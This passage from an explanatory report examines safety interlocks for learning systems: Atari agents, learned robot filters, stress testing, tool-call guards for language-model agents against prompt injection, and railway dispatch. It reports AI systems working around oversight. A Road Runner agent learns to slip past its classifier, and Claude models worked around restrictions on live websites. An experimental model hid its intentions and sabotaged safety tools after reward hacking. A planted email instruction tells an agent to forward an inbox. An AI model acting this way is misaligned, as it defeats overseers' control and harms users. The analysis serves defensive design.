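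If the filter detects the fault and stops intervening, as the F-16 system does, the policy's commands go directly to the machine. A policy that always commands full speed would be dangerous immediately.

Changing the filter can cause problems even when the new one is safe. A policy that constantly proposes actions beyond a barrier filter's limit receives small corrections, but a switching filter might respond to the same proposals with repeated full braking. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) examines a related change, in which agents train with an exact mask and later use one predicted by a neural network. The agents performed about as well as those trained without a mask, but no better, because the predicted mask led to situations unlike those in training. Small changes may do little harm. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that all their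 policies flew more smoothly when the filter used in testing looked further ahead to choose corrections than the one used in training.

A policy may also run on a machine that differs from the one it trained on. In *Learning When to Act*, one policy balanced a pole on a cart, and the protective layer overrode it on about 0.04% of steps. When the researchers reduced the mass by 30%, the rate rose to 13.9%. Every run still ended safely because the layer was on, but the low override rate in the original tests had not shown that the policy could manage without the layer on a different machine. Training with masses that varied by up to 40% removed this sensitivity to mass.

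Some machines may not be able to run the filter. Yang and colleagues note that humanoid robots have limited computing power and imprecise estimates of their own state, which makes filtering during use difficult. If engineers train a policy with a filter in simulation and then deploy it on the robot without one, they could first discover that the policy depends on the filter when the robot falls on a real staircase.

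## Do learners find gaps in the interlock?

Learners can find a gap in an interlock by trial and error and then use it routinely. The clearest example is still the Road Runner agent of 2017. Later studies have found many gaps in learned interlocks, but most did not train a learner behind the interlock to see whether it would exploit the gaps.

### The Atari experiments

Saunders and colleagues wanted agents to learn Atari games without causing a single catastrophe. They ruled out entering a forbidden area in Pong, losing a life in Road Runner, and shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. A last-moment correction could prevent each of these, so the person watching needed no skill at the game.

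After about 4.5 hours of slowed-down play, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over and supervised the agent at full speed for 12 to 24 hours. Saunders and colleagues set it to block doubtful actions too, accepting some unnecessary blocks to miss fewer catastrophes.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. The Pong classifier also worked on agents it had not learned from. One of these agents had previously trained on a version of Pong that rewarded it for entering the forbidden area, and the classifier blocked all its attempts to enter. The classifier could therefore restrain an agent that had already learned to cause the catastrophe. The result is weaker evidence about an agent that is still rewarded for entering the forbidden area, because ordinary Pong gives no points for doing so.

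The Pong agent never fully stopped proposing the forbidden move, apparently because it kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The classifier blocked these attempts and the agent received a penalty each time, so they were not exploitation.

After about 16 million frames, the Road Runner agent learned to die for points, and its death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The classifier had also failed during a few earlier, shorter spikes in deaths, but the agent's score fell during those.

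Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the classifier. Retraining it reduced the average from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001, or one death every 10,000 frames. Without oversight, the average was 0.005.

More examples might have helped, but collecting them takes time:

hours of watching = time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

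An agent that has learned to avoid catastrophes provides few examples for training the classifier to recognise them. In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds to check each frame, and 120 examples were enough. The agent at first attempted a catastrophe every 166 frames, so collecting the examples took about 4.4 hours. After it learned to avoid them, it attempted one only about every 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) describes a follow-up that reduced the human time by combining a trained blocker with a learner that needs less experience.

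### When a gap becomes an exploit

A learner will come to exploit a gap only if four conditions hold:

1. The interlock has a gap.
2. Using the gap earns more reward than the alternatives.
3. Exploration reaches the gap.
4. Training continues afterwards.

All four held in Road Runner. The agent was penalised only when the classifier blocked an action, so it received no extra penalty for a death that the classifier missed. Penalising the death itself would have weakened the incentive to get past the classifier, and this is often practical because a collision is easier to detect than to predict.

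The following invented example shows how a rare error can become common. Suppose a learner makes one dangerous proposal per episode. The classifier blocks 999 out of 1,000 of them, but misses the one that comes from an unusual position. Each miss earns extra reward, and training then doubles the odds that the next dangerous proposal will come from that position. On average, the numbers develop like this:

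| Misses so far | Episodes so far | Share of dangerous proposals the classifier misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1,941 | 3% |
| 10 | 2,006 | 51% |
| 15 | 2,013 | 97% |

The classifier stays the same while the mix of proposals changes. An engineer who reviewed the records after 1,900 episodes would find about four misses and might conclude that the classifier was 99.8% reliable. About 110 episodes later, it would be missing nearly everything. If the misses earned no extra reward, or if training had stopped, the miss rate would have stayed at 0.1%.

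A real learner's odds of using an exploit do not double so neatly, and it may forget the exploit or never repeat it. But many algorithms make a rewarded action more likely each time the learner tries it, so exploit use could plausibly stay rare for a long time and then rise suddenly. The Road Runner agent's record looked much like this.

A learner doesn't need a concept of the interlock to find gaps in it. Saunders and colleagues describe their agent as randomly searching for inputs that fool the classifier. The agent could not inspect the classifier, and it saw only a small grey version of the colour image that the classifier used. It only had to die in various places and repeat what scored well. A language model that can read a description of its interlock may be different.

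### Gaps in learned filters

Many recent filters for robots rely on a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after each action. The filter learns from these predictions which situations are dangerous, so it may rate a hazard as safe if the world model's training data contained nothing like it.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The world model's training data contained no images of the car inside one of the hazards. When the model had to predict what would happen there, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

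Seo and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack without toppling the top one. Across 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41% of the time without a filter and 30% with an ordinary learned filter. They then trained several networks to make the same prediction and had the filter treat strong disagreement between them as dangerous. This reduced failures to 20%, but the arm ran out of time in 8% of runs, up from 1%.

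Disagreement between the networks is a useful warning only if their predictions differ when they are wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' predictions still agreed, and the filter let the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each prediction with the next camera image. When recent errors are large, it evaluates the action across a wider range of possible situations and uses the worst result.

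This filter was tested against three others in 480 runs on a real robot arm that had to use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the world model received outdated camera images, the filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the next best. But it can respond only after the world model has made an error, so it would not prevent an accident that follows directly from the first error.

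The failures in these experiments do not show learners exploiting gaps in the interlock. Seo and colleagues used a policy that had finished training, and sometimes a human operator. Cao and Bansal's hardware runs replayed recorded movements. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) did train a learner behind a learned safety policy, and the number of mistakes ranged from none to more than 25, depending on how the safety policy's training had gone. In its pole-balancing task, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, because the switch came too late. This suggests that the filter was weak rather than that the learner had found a rewarding way past it.

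Zhang and colleagues came closer to a direct test. In their line task, the reward draws the learner out of the safe region, so the learner would benefit from any gap at the edge. They varied how much weight the filter's training gave to safety relative to leaving proposals unchanged. Runs were safe 99.99% of the time with half the usual weight, but only 0.01% of the time with a quarter. The same change in the Circle task, where a simulated car gains by driving fast near a wall, reduced safe runs only to 95%. Because the filter and the policy trained together, these results cannot show whether the learner had to search for a gap or the weak filter would have failed with almost any policy.

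Zhang and colleagues trained the new policy behind the finished, full-strength filter. It had the same incentive to leave the safe region and could practise against a fixed filter, yet 99.98% of runs were safe on the line and 100% were safe in the Circle task. This is the best evidence here that a good learned filter can withstand a learner. But it comes from three training runs per task, and Zhang and colleagues evaluated the safest of three late versions of each policy, which could hide an exploit that appeared only temporarily.

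### Wrong models and missing hazards

A shield computed from an exact model has a gap only if its rule or its threshold allows one. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's grid worlds, an opponent chased the learner, and the program computed the shield for the opponent's worst possible moves. The shielded learner could concentrate on its task, while an unshielded one never learned to escape and kept getting caught. The software had generated the model from the grid world itself, which engineers working on a real machine cannot do.

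A model that was correct at first can become wrong when the environment changes. Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues (2023), in *Fear Field*, trained a learner to cross a frozen lake, a ten-by-ten grid with 16 holes. Its shield used a small neural network to predict each move. For 350 episodes the learner never fell in. The researchers then made the ice slippery, so that every action moved the learner two squares instead of one. The shield still predicted one-square moves, so it let the learner fall into holes until the program had collected enough new data to retrain the network.

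To fix this, they enlarged the forbidden area around each hole by the distance between the predicted and actual positions. This cut the average rate of unsafe states from 0.0156% to 0.00179%, and 60% of the 50 trials had none. In two trials, though, the learner never recovered after the ice returned to normal, because it kept falling into holes and so never collected the data needed to correct the model.

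The learner on the ice lost 100 points for falling in, so training pushed it away from the gap, and it was not exploiting the outdated model. The same mismatch would be more dangerous if the hazardous behaviour were rewarded, as it would be for a delivery robot that saves time by taking corners faster than its shield's model of the tyres allows.

A wrong model also creates a problem for the filter's backup policies. Seo and colleagues, and Cao and Bansal, studied filters that learn these policies by reinforcement learning within the world model, so the policies are learners too. In the example of the car that jumps to safety, a backup policy could learn to escape danger by driving into the unseen hazard.

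*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this problem a general definition. Let J be the return that a policy π earns under the true model T or the learned model T′. The two models are exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

The learned model gives a higher value to the policy that is worse in reality. If policies may change over time, any two models will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof does not show that training will find such a pair, or that the difference is large enough to matter, but it does mean that making a world model more accurate will not usually remove every reversal.

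Finally, a filter can work perfectly and still allow a hazard that its rule leaves out. Zhang and colleagues' humanoid robot, for example, fell over to avoid people. The researchers intended it to put avoiding people ahead of staying upright, and they used the reward to discourage hard impacts, especially to the head and hands. In demonstrations, the real robot fell onto its legs and torso. If a fall could itself hurt someone, the same training would still favour falling, and the filter would not intervene.

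### Searching for failures on purpose

Engineers can use a learner's ability to find gaps before a system goes into service. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement-learning program controls the surroundings of the system under test, such as the movements of nearby aircraft, and earns reward for making the system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses this reward:

- R_E, a bonus, if the run ends in a failure
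- −d if it ends without one, where d is how close the run came to a failure
- log ρ at every other step, where ρ is the probability of what happened in that step

The distance d measures how close the program is to finding a failure. Adding up the logarithms of the event probabilities favours sequences of likely events, so the program searches for the most probable failure. It chooses only the random seeds that drive the simulator and needs no access to the system's internal workings.

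The researchers applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. Like an interlock, it must recognise danger in time, but it isn't one because the pilot carries out the instruction. The program searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and in 18 of them found a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found none.

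One failure arose because a pilot takes five seconds to respond. The system told one of two aircraft to climb, but they crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. In some encounters between three aircraft, all three received the same instruction and kept converging. The development team already knew of this problem and was working on it.

The program searched specifically for failures, and many of the sequences it found were extremely unlikely, so the figure of 18 in 100 is not an accident rate. In ordinary simulations, ACAS X had between 17% and 54% fewer near-collisions than the system it was to replace. A search that finds no failures also doesn't prove that none exist. The results nevertheless contributed to the system's certification.

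The same method can compare two versions of a system by rewarding failures that occur in only one of them. In 2,700 encounters, the program found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only the older system failed. An engineer could run this comparison whenever an interlock changes. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars and found that deep reinforcement learning discovered more likely failures than the tree search used for ACAS X, with less computation.

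Testing an interlock for a learner would probably require one change to the search program's reward. The program would also choose the learner's proposed actions, and the reward should not penalize improbable ones. A proposal that today's policy makes once in a million steps may become routine after more training, so its present probability is a poor guide to the future risk. Weather, sensor noise and other events outside the learner's control could keep their usual probabilities.

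## What happens with language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model with access to software tools, such as an email account, a payment service or a command line. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments (for a payment, the recipient and amount). An ordinary program then carries out the call. An interlock for such an agent sits between the model and the tools and checks each call against explicit rules.

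An interlock on a language-model agent is a rule enforced outside the model, so it still applies when the model makes a mistake or somebody tricks it. An instruction in the model's prompt, such as "never pay anyone outside the company", is not an interlock, because the model can misread or ignore it. Much of the work on these interlocks concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent reads and follows them.

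### One tool call, step by step

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent working through a to-do list that arrived by email. The tasks are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model follows it.

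By this point, Progent's rules allow the agent to find the to-do email, read the 20 most recent emails, look up the user's Slack details and send Slack messages to the user. The model now proposes an email to the stranger. Progent handles the call as follows:

1. It collects every rule about the email-sending tool.
2. It puts the rules that forbid calls ahead of the rules that allow them.
3. It inserts the call's actual arguments into each rule's conditions.
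4. It blocks the call if a forbidding rule applies, and executes it unchanged if only an allowing rule applies. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

Progent blocks the model's call to send an email because no rule covers sending email. The model receives an error message that gives the reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments. It then posts the summary to Slack, which the rules allow, and finishes the task.

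As on the railway, the model requests an action and a separate program decides whether to permit it. The program always gives the same answer to the same call under the same rules, whatever reasoning led the model to propose it. Software agents have an advantage over drones because refusal is often a safe replacement action. An unsent email rarely hurts anyone, but a refusal halfway through a series of payments could leave the accounts wrong.

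### Rules, guarantees and results

Nobody can write rules by hand for every request a user might make, so Progent has a language model write the first set from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. For instance, once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, an update can restrict messages to that name.

An attacker's text could also influence these updates, so Progent compares each proposed rule set, P′, with the current one, P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the update takes effect automatically only if

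A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other update needs approval. An SMT solver, a more general relative of the satisfiability solvers that engineers use on railway interlockings, makes the comparison. This guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval, but not that the first rule set was right or that the approver is careful.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 70 tools and 97 user tasks in office work, messaging, travel and banking. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without protection and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task completion stayed about the same on both benchmarks.

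In these runs, every expansion of the rules was approved automatically, to represent a careless user. The runs therefore show how well a language model writes rules, but provide little evidence about the guarantee. On AgentDojo, the first rule set alone, with no updates, cut the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed such a review. Progent also helped models that already resisted attacks well. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

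*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses a simpler rule language, in which each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. One rule, triggered by a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider. Reconsideration is not an interlock, because it returns the decision to the model.

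AgentSpec enforces a rule whenever the rule's trigger and conditions are met, but allows any action that no rule covers. It therefore protects only against hazards that someone anticipated, whereas Progent blocks unlisted calls by default.

In tests, a household robot agent with hand-written rules produced no dangerous outcomes in ten categories of hazard. Without the rules, it completed none of the dangerous tasks in one category and up to 79% in the others. With the rules, the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

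Wang and colleagues also gave a programming agent 750 risky requests. The agent prepared to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those runs, or 79%. The paper's figure of over 90% seems to leave out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw the request called for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 runs, or 91%. They flagged only 3 of 25 runs of code that leaks information through side effects. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless, and let those continue.

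People wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks. In a more demanding test, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules after seeing a tenth of the cases, then tried the rules on the rest. The rules caught 87.26% of the risky code but only 70.96% of the robot's hazards.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, controls where information can go. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One sees the user's request and writes a plan as a Python program. The other reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the security rules before every tool call.

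If an attacker edits a document to give the wrong address for a confidential report, the planned program will still try to send the report there. But the interpreter has recorded that the address came from an untrusted document and can block the call. The design guarantees that untrusted text cannot add steps to the plan or send data where the rules forbid it, but it does not guarantee that the rules forbid the right things.

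*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss in task completion comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design, while Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools.

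### Why coverage is harder than on a railway

The signaller at the junction could request only two routes, so engineers could list every conflict in a table. A tool-using agent can put almost anything into the arguments of a tool call, including whole programs if the tool is a command line. Blocking unlisted calls keeps the list of permissions short, but a single permission to run programs can allow an enormous range of actions.

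Many commands can also have the same effect. A rule against deleting a file might block only the delete command, but a program can also destroy the contents by overwriting them. A limit of $1,000 per payment allows two payments of $600 to the same person. An interlocking rarely has this problem, because every request for a route over a set of points involves the same physical equipment.

Whether an action is hazardous also depends on what or whom it affects. AgentSpec's robot may pour water on a houseplant but not on a laptop, and its rule relies on a list of objects that are allowed to get wet. Whether it should pour water on an unlisted object depends on what the object is. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' banking example, a payment to "Bob" is routine if Bob is the user's son but may be a mistake if he is a new colleague.

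Progent's remaining failures on ASB mostly involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that people could tell them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. Some harmful behaviour involves no forbidden call. For example, an attacker might persuade a shopping agent to prefer one product among several acceptable ones, or to give the user misleading advice in plain text.

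*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) stresses that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that writing those rules by hand is error-prone. Control tables contain errors too, but railway engineers can check them against long-established signalling principles, while people writing rules for an office assistant have no comparable list of everything that could go wrong.

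Some tool calls may also bypass the interlock. Progent can run as a separate server that intercepts an agent's traffic, but it then cannot check calls to tools built into the agent, however good its rules are.

### Workarounds in practice

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on unintended actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The report covers both tests and everyday work inside the company. In most of the reported cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies.

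Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), which quotes the report, access will stay off until the company confirms that its safeguards and monitoring can stop such behaviour. Anthropic also noted that many of the tasks had been ambiguous or impossible, and that models often try unintended strategies when they cannot complete a task.

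Anthropic had earlier introduced a classifier to detect models trying to probe or escape a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks a flagged action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Ending the task gives the model no second attempt, whereas Progent's error message prompts it to try again. But a classifier has to recognise each dangerous action, and the one in Road Runner eventually failed to do so. Cutting the internet connection works without recognising dangerous actions, but it rules out every test that needs the live internet.

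### Three claims about workarounds

It is tempting to describe these cases as learners adapting around an interlock. That description combines three claims that need different evidence:

- A model that meets a barrier sometimes tries something else.
- Training rewarded the model for getting round barriers.
- Training with this particular barrier in place taught the model to get round it.

There is good evidence that models try something else. Some comes from Anthropic's cases, and more comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real sessions with programming agents for the research organisation Transluce. About 2% of the sessions contained severe evasion of monitoring, such as merging changes into the main version of a program without authorisation. An interlock would have blocked such a merge, so at least some of these barriers were only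 instructions.

It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use. All six models behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and a wrong explanation of that purpose made its results worse. Failure rates from tests may therefore overstate the problem.

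Trying something else is also often the right response. The agent that switched from email to Slack did what the user wanted. The danger is that an agent will look for another way to produce the effect the interlock was meant to prevent.

Some evidence suggests that training can reward getting round a check. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 Anthropic paper on reward hacking, or earning reward without doing the task as intended. Anthropic trained an experimental model on real programming tasks used in Claude's development. The model began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do either. The experiment shows that training can produce such behaviour, but does not establish what caused the cases in the October report.

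A more ordinary cause may be training that rewards finished tasks, which probably teaches a model to try again when a tool fails. Progent returns an error message when it blocks a call, much as a broken tool would, so a model could respond to a refusal the same way even if it had never trained behind an interlock.

The clearest evidence for the claim that training behind a particular barrier teaches a way around it comes from much smaller learners, such as the Road Runner agent. The conditions that let a learner exploit a barrier could also hold for a language model, which might find a way around it faster. The Road Runner agent learned only that a move had failed, while an agent using Progent receives a message identifying the condition its call broke. That helps an honest agent correct its request, but during training it could equally help a learner find a harmful variant that the rules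 allow.

Progent's and AgentSpec's results cannot settle this, because both teams tested ready-made models that did not learn from the refusals.

A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, with the barrier active for only one of them. Researchers would then count how often each copy got around that barrier and a second barrier that was new to both. If both copies got around the barriers more often than before training, and about equally often, the cause would be a general habit of persistence. If the copy trained with the barrier got around it more often than the other copy did, but showed no such difference on the second barrier, it would have learned the first barrier's gaps.

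## How should an interlock be designed for a policy that trains behind it?

Suppose a railway wants a learned dispatcher for the small junction where a main line and a branch merge into one platform track. The dispatcher sees the timetable and the trains' positions, requests routes from the interlocking, and earns reward for punctual trains. The interlocking keeps its control table and its proof, but its designers still have to decide what the learner may request, which sensors the interlocking reads, how it handles a refusal, what it logs, what it reports to the learner, and what earns reward.

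### What railways have tried

Deutsche Bahn, the German national railway, has developed a similar system in simulation. *Intelligent Railway Capacity and Traffic Management Using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Roets and colleagues) describes a learner that chooses each train's speed and the setting of the points ahead of it. The learner sends these choices as requests to a separate interlocking, which is solely responsible for preventing collisions. On a model of the network around Magdeburg, with 29 stations and 17 to 41 trains, the learner completed 94% of train runs, even when a busy track was blocked. A program that ran every train at full speed along a randomly chosen path completed about 15%, because most of its trains ended up in congestion or deadlock.

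That program is a weak baseline. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025) compares its learner with a stronger one, but only on speed. The learner produces a schedule in under 30 seconds, while classical methods need over an hour for 35 trains. Neither account reports how many requests the interlocking refused, so the results don't show whether the learner depends on the interlocking.

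*Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler simulator in which trains move on a grid. One policy decided when each train should depart, another chose its path, and a mask removed infeasible moves. With 80 trains, at most 5% got stuck in deadlocks, but only about half reached their destinations. The departure policy held many trains back until too little time remained for the journey.

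In *How to ensure a safe control strategy?*, Zhao (2023) trained policies to drive trains on a simulated metro line in Chengdu, with a shield to enforce the speed limit. No train exceeded the limit. With the shield alone, trained policies still needed an average of 18 to 136 corrections per run, depending on the section of line and the algorithm. Zhao then added a search for better replacement actions and a second network that imitated the highest-scoring runs, including the shield's corrections. These additions cut the average to between 0 and 0.34 corrections per run with the SAC algorithm, and to between 0.2 and 27 with DDPG.

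Railways are more cautious in daily service. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* describes a system used on four busy parts of the German network. The system combines machine learning with other methods and recommends a plan every minute, but a human dispatcher makes the final decision.

### Requests, sensors and margins

The simplest choice is to give the learner the signaller's usual controls, so it can request route 1, request route 2, cancel or wait. The interlocking's proof already covers every sequence of these requests. Letting the learner also set train speeds, as Deutsche Bahn does, gives it more ways to keep traffic moving. But the proof holds only if trains stop at red signals, so the railway would then need separate protection on every train.

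The learner should not be able to release a stuck route or authorise a driver to pass a red signal, so a failed track circuit will hold up traffic until a person steps in. Cancelling a route can turn a signal red in front of a driver, so the interlocking could limit how often the learner cancels, while staff keep an unlimited cancel button for emergencies.

The interlocking should read the track circuits and point detectors directly instead of relying on data from the learner. Position reports from the trains could let them run closer together. The most advanced level of the European train control standard relies on such reports, but ter Beek, Fantechi and Gnesi (2025), in *Formal Methods for Industrial Critical Systems*, write that the difficulty of computing exact positions has so far kept it out of service. A learner makes sensor errors more serious because it may shift traffic to the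 places where they occur. Adding an axle counter beside each track circuit would help if the route stayed locked whenever the two disagreed, though this would cost money and cause more delays.

A permissive interlocking lets more trains through but leaves less margin for error. In Pranger and Könighofer's lava world, the risk threshold determined how far the shield kept the learner from the lava. At the junction, a shorter overlap beyond signal 3 would add capacity but leave less room for a late-braking train.

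The learner can also change how often trains need that margin. Suppose drivers overrun a red signal once in 50,000 approaches. If 40 trains a day approach signal 3 at red, one will overrun it about every 1,250 days. If the learner finds that bringing trains right up to the signal saves time, and 80 a day now approach it at red, there will be an overrun about every 625 days, though the interlock would still permit every request. The designers should therefore choose the overlap for the traffic the learner could create, not only for past traffic.

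### Refusals, records and explanations

When the interlock refuses a request, the signal should stay red and the request should lapse, as a signaller's would. Keeping a signal red is easier than correcting a moving train. Zhao's shield had to find a replacement command within a control cycle of about 200 milliseconds, though most calculations took less than 20 milliseconds.

If refusals carry no penalty, the learner can request both routes every second and take whichever becomes available first. Trains would run safely but in an arbitrary order. The designers can check for this by comparing the learner with a program that requests everything all the time. If the learner is no more punctual than that program, training has added nothing useful. Zhao ran a similar test with a train that always demanded full power. On one section, the shield corrected it 102 times, compared with 48 times for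 a policy trained on another section.

Alternatively, the interlocking could send the learner a list of available routes before each choice. This would prevent most refusals, but the learner might never find out which routes conflict, and agents trained with such a mask can lose much of their ability without it. In either case, the interlocking must check the chosen route.

The interlocking should keep its own log of every request, its response, the reason, the sensor readings and the policy version. Designers need to decide separately how to record refusals in the training data. If a refused request for route 2 is recorded as "wait", the learner cannot see that it was refused. Recording it as "request route 2" would show the learner the wasted time, but would also give even Q-learning, which Deutsche Bahn uses in a modified form, a reason to seek situations with fewer refusals. That incentive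 is probably acceptable here, provided the learner cannot reach an off switch or a less protected part of the railway.

Imitating good runs, as Zhao did, is another way to teach the learner to propose safe actions. But a run may score well because it used a gap in the interlock, and the learner would then copy that behavior too.

The interlocking can also return a reason when it refuses a request, such as "platform occupied", which helps the learner time its next attempt. Detailed reasons might help the learner find gaps, but withholding them gives little protection, since the Road Runner agent found its gap without access to the classifier. At the junction, the learner could infer most of the reasons from the trains' positions. The designers might still withhold a list of unreliable track circuits, because it would show where the proof's assumptions are most likely to fail, though the learner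 would then sometimes send trains towards a faulty section and delay them.

### What to reward

Deutsche Bahn's learner earns one point for each stop a train reaches and one for its destination, and points earned sooner count for more. For the junction, suppose the learner loses one point per minute of delay. The designers could also subtract w points for each request the interlock refuses, since penalties for overridden actions have often reduced learners' dependence on the interlock in experiments.

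A large penalty can make the learner timid. Imagine that a train is waiting for route 1 while another clears the platform. A request now has a 60% chance of success, and a request in half a minute is certain to succeed. If the first request fails, the learner has to wait the half minute anyway. The average costs are:

request now: 0.4 × (w + 0.5) = 0.4w + 0.2

wait: 0.5

Requesting now is better than waiting only if w is below 0.75. With a penalty of 2, the learner would always wait, even though a refused request endangers nobody. The designers can avoid this by penalising only refusals the learner could have foreseen, such as when it requests route 2 while it can see that route 1 is locked.

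A low number of refusals is therefore not a sufficient goal. When Zhao moved an SAC policy trained on one section to seven others, it needed no corrections, but on three of them it took about twice the scheduled time. A policy can also become overcautious without an override penalty, as Castagna and colleagues' policy did when they trained it to imitate a search program.

Penalising refusals may also train the learner to hide them. Suppose the log counts a refusal only when a request lapses after one second. A learner that cancels doubtful requests after half a second would avoid the penalty, and its refusals would go unlogged. The interlock should count each refusal as soon as it rejects the request. Designers should also keep some safety metrics out of the reward, so that training does not directly optimise the figures they use to check the policy.

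The simulation should penalize the learner far more for an actual collision or signal overrun than for a refusal. Otherwise the learner could receive a smaller penalty for a hazard the interlocking misses than for one it catches.

### A hazard outside the control table

Suppose ambulances reach a hospital by a road that crosses the branch just before signal 2. The main line carries more passengers, so the designers give its delays more weight. Training teaches the learner to hold branch trains at signal 2, because this raises its reward. One day, a long train held there blocks the road for 12 minutes while an ambulance waits.

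The interlocking has worked correctly throughout. Its control table covers conflicts between trains, and a stationary train at a red signal is normally safe. The refusal log has no relevant entry because the learner didn't request route 2. Ter Beek, Fantechi and Gnesi note that traffic supervision systems can be safety-critical even when other equipment prevents collisions, for example when staff use them to start a rescue.

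The designers could notice the problem before an ambulance is delayed by recording how long trains stand on each section and comparing the times with those under human dispatchers. They could also go through the track plan with the emergency services and ask what would happen if a train stood at each signal for an hour. Past accidents can also reveal hazards the designers missed. *D48.1 Autonomous Route Setting (AnRS) conceptual studies* (Lamm, Parrilla Ayuso and Díaz Serrano, 2025) derived test cases for a planned European route-setting system from accident reports.

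A penalty for blocking the road might reduce the problem, but a later change to the reward could bring it back. A stronger remedy is to add another signal before the road and clear it only if the train has room to stop beyond the crossing or can continue through the junction. This rule would apply to every future policy, but it would make some branch trains wait further out, and the railway would have to verify the new control table.

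### Checks after every change

If only the policy changes, the proof of the interlocking remains valid. The designers still need to test the new policy, because it may rely more on the interlocking or be more likely to violate the proof's assumptions. If the track plan, control table or interlocking software changes, they must also repeat the proof. If the trains or timetable change, they need to recheck braking distances and train detection.

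Before each new policy goes into service, the designers should freeze it and run it in simulation with the interlocking off, counting how often it requests conflicting routes. They should also search again for gaps, using a stress-testing program that controls both the requests and the equipment faults. The new policy could then spend some weeks advising human dispatchers before it sends requests itself.

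Simulation provides limited evidence about rare failures. If a policy runs for n independent simulated days without a failure, the designers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n per day, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.05. Three thousand days without a failure therefore support a rate below about one per thousand days, provided the simulated days resemble real ones. Retraining creates a new policy, so the count starts again.

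In service, the number of refused requests is useful mainly in combination with other figures:

| Refused requests | Other change | Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Timetable unchanged | Growing dependence, or a faulty sensor | Sensor logs, and the policy with the interlocking off |
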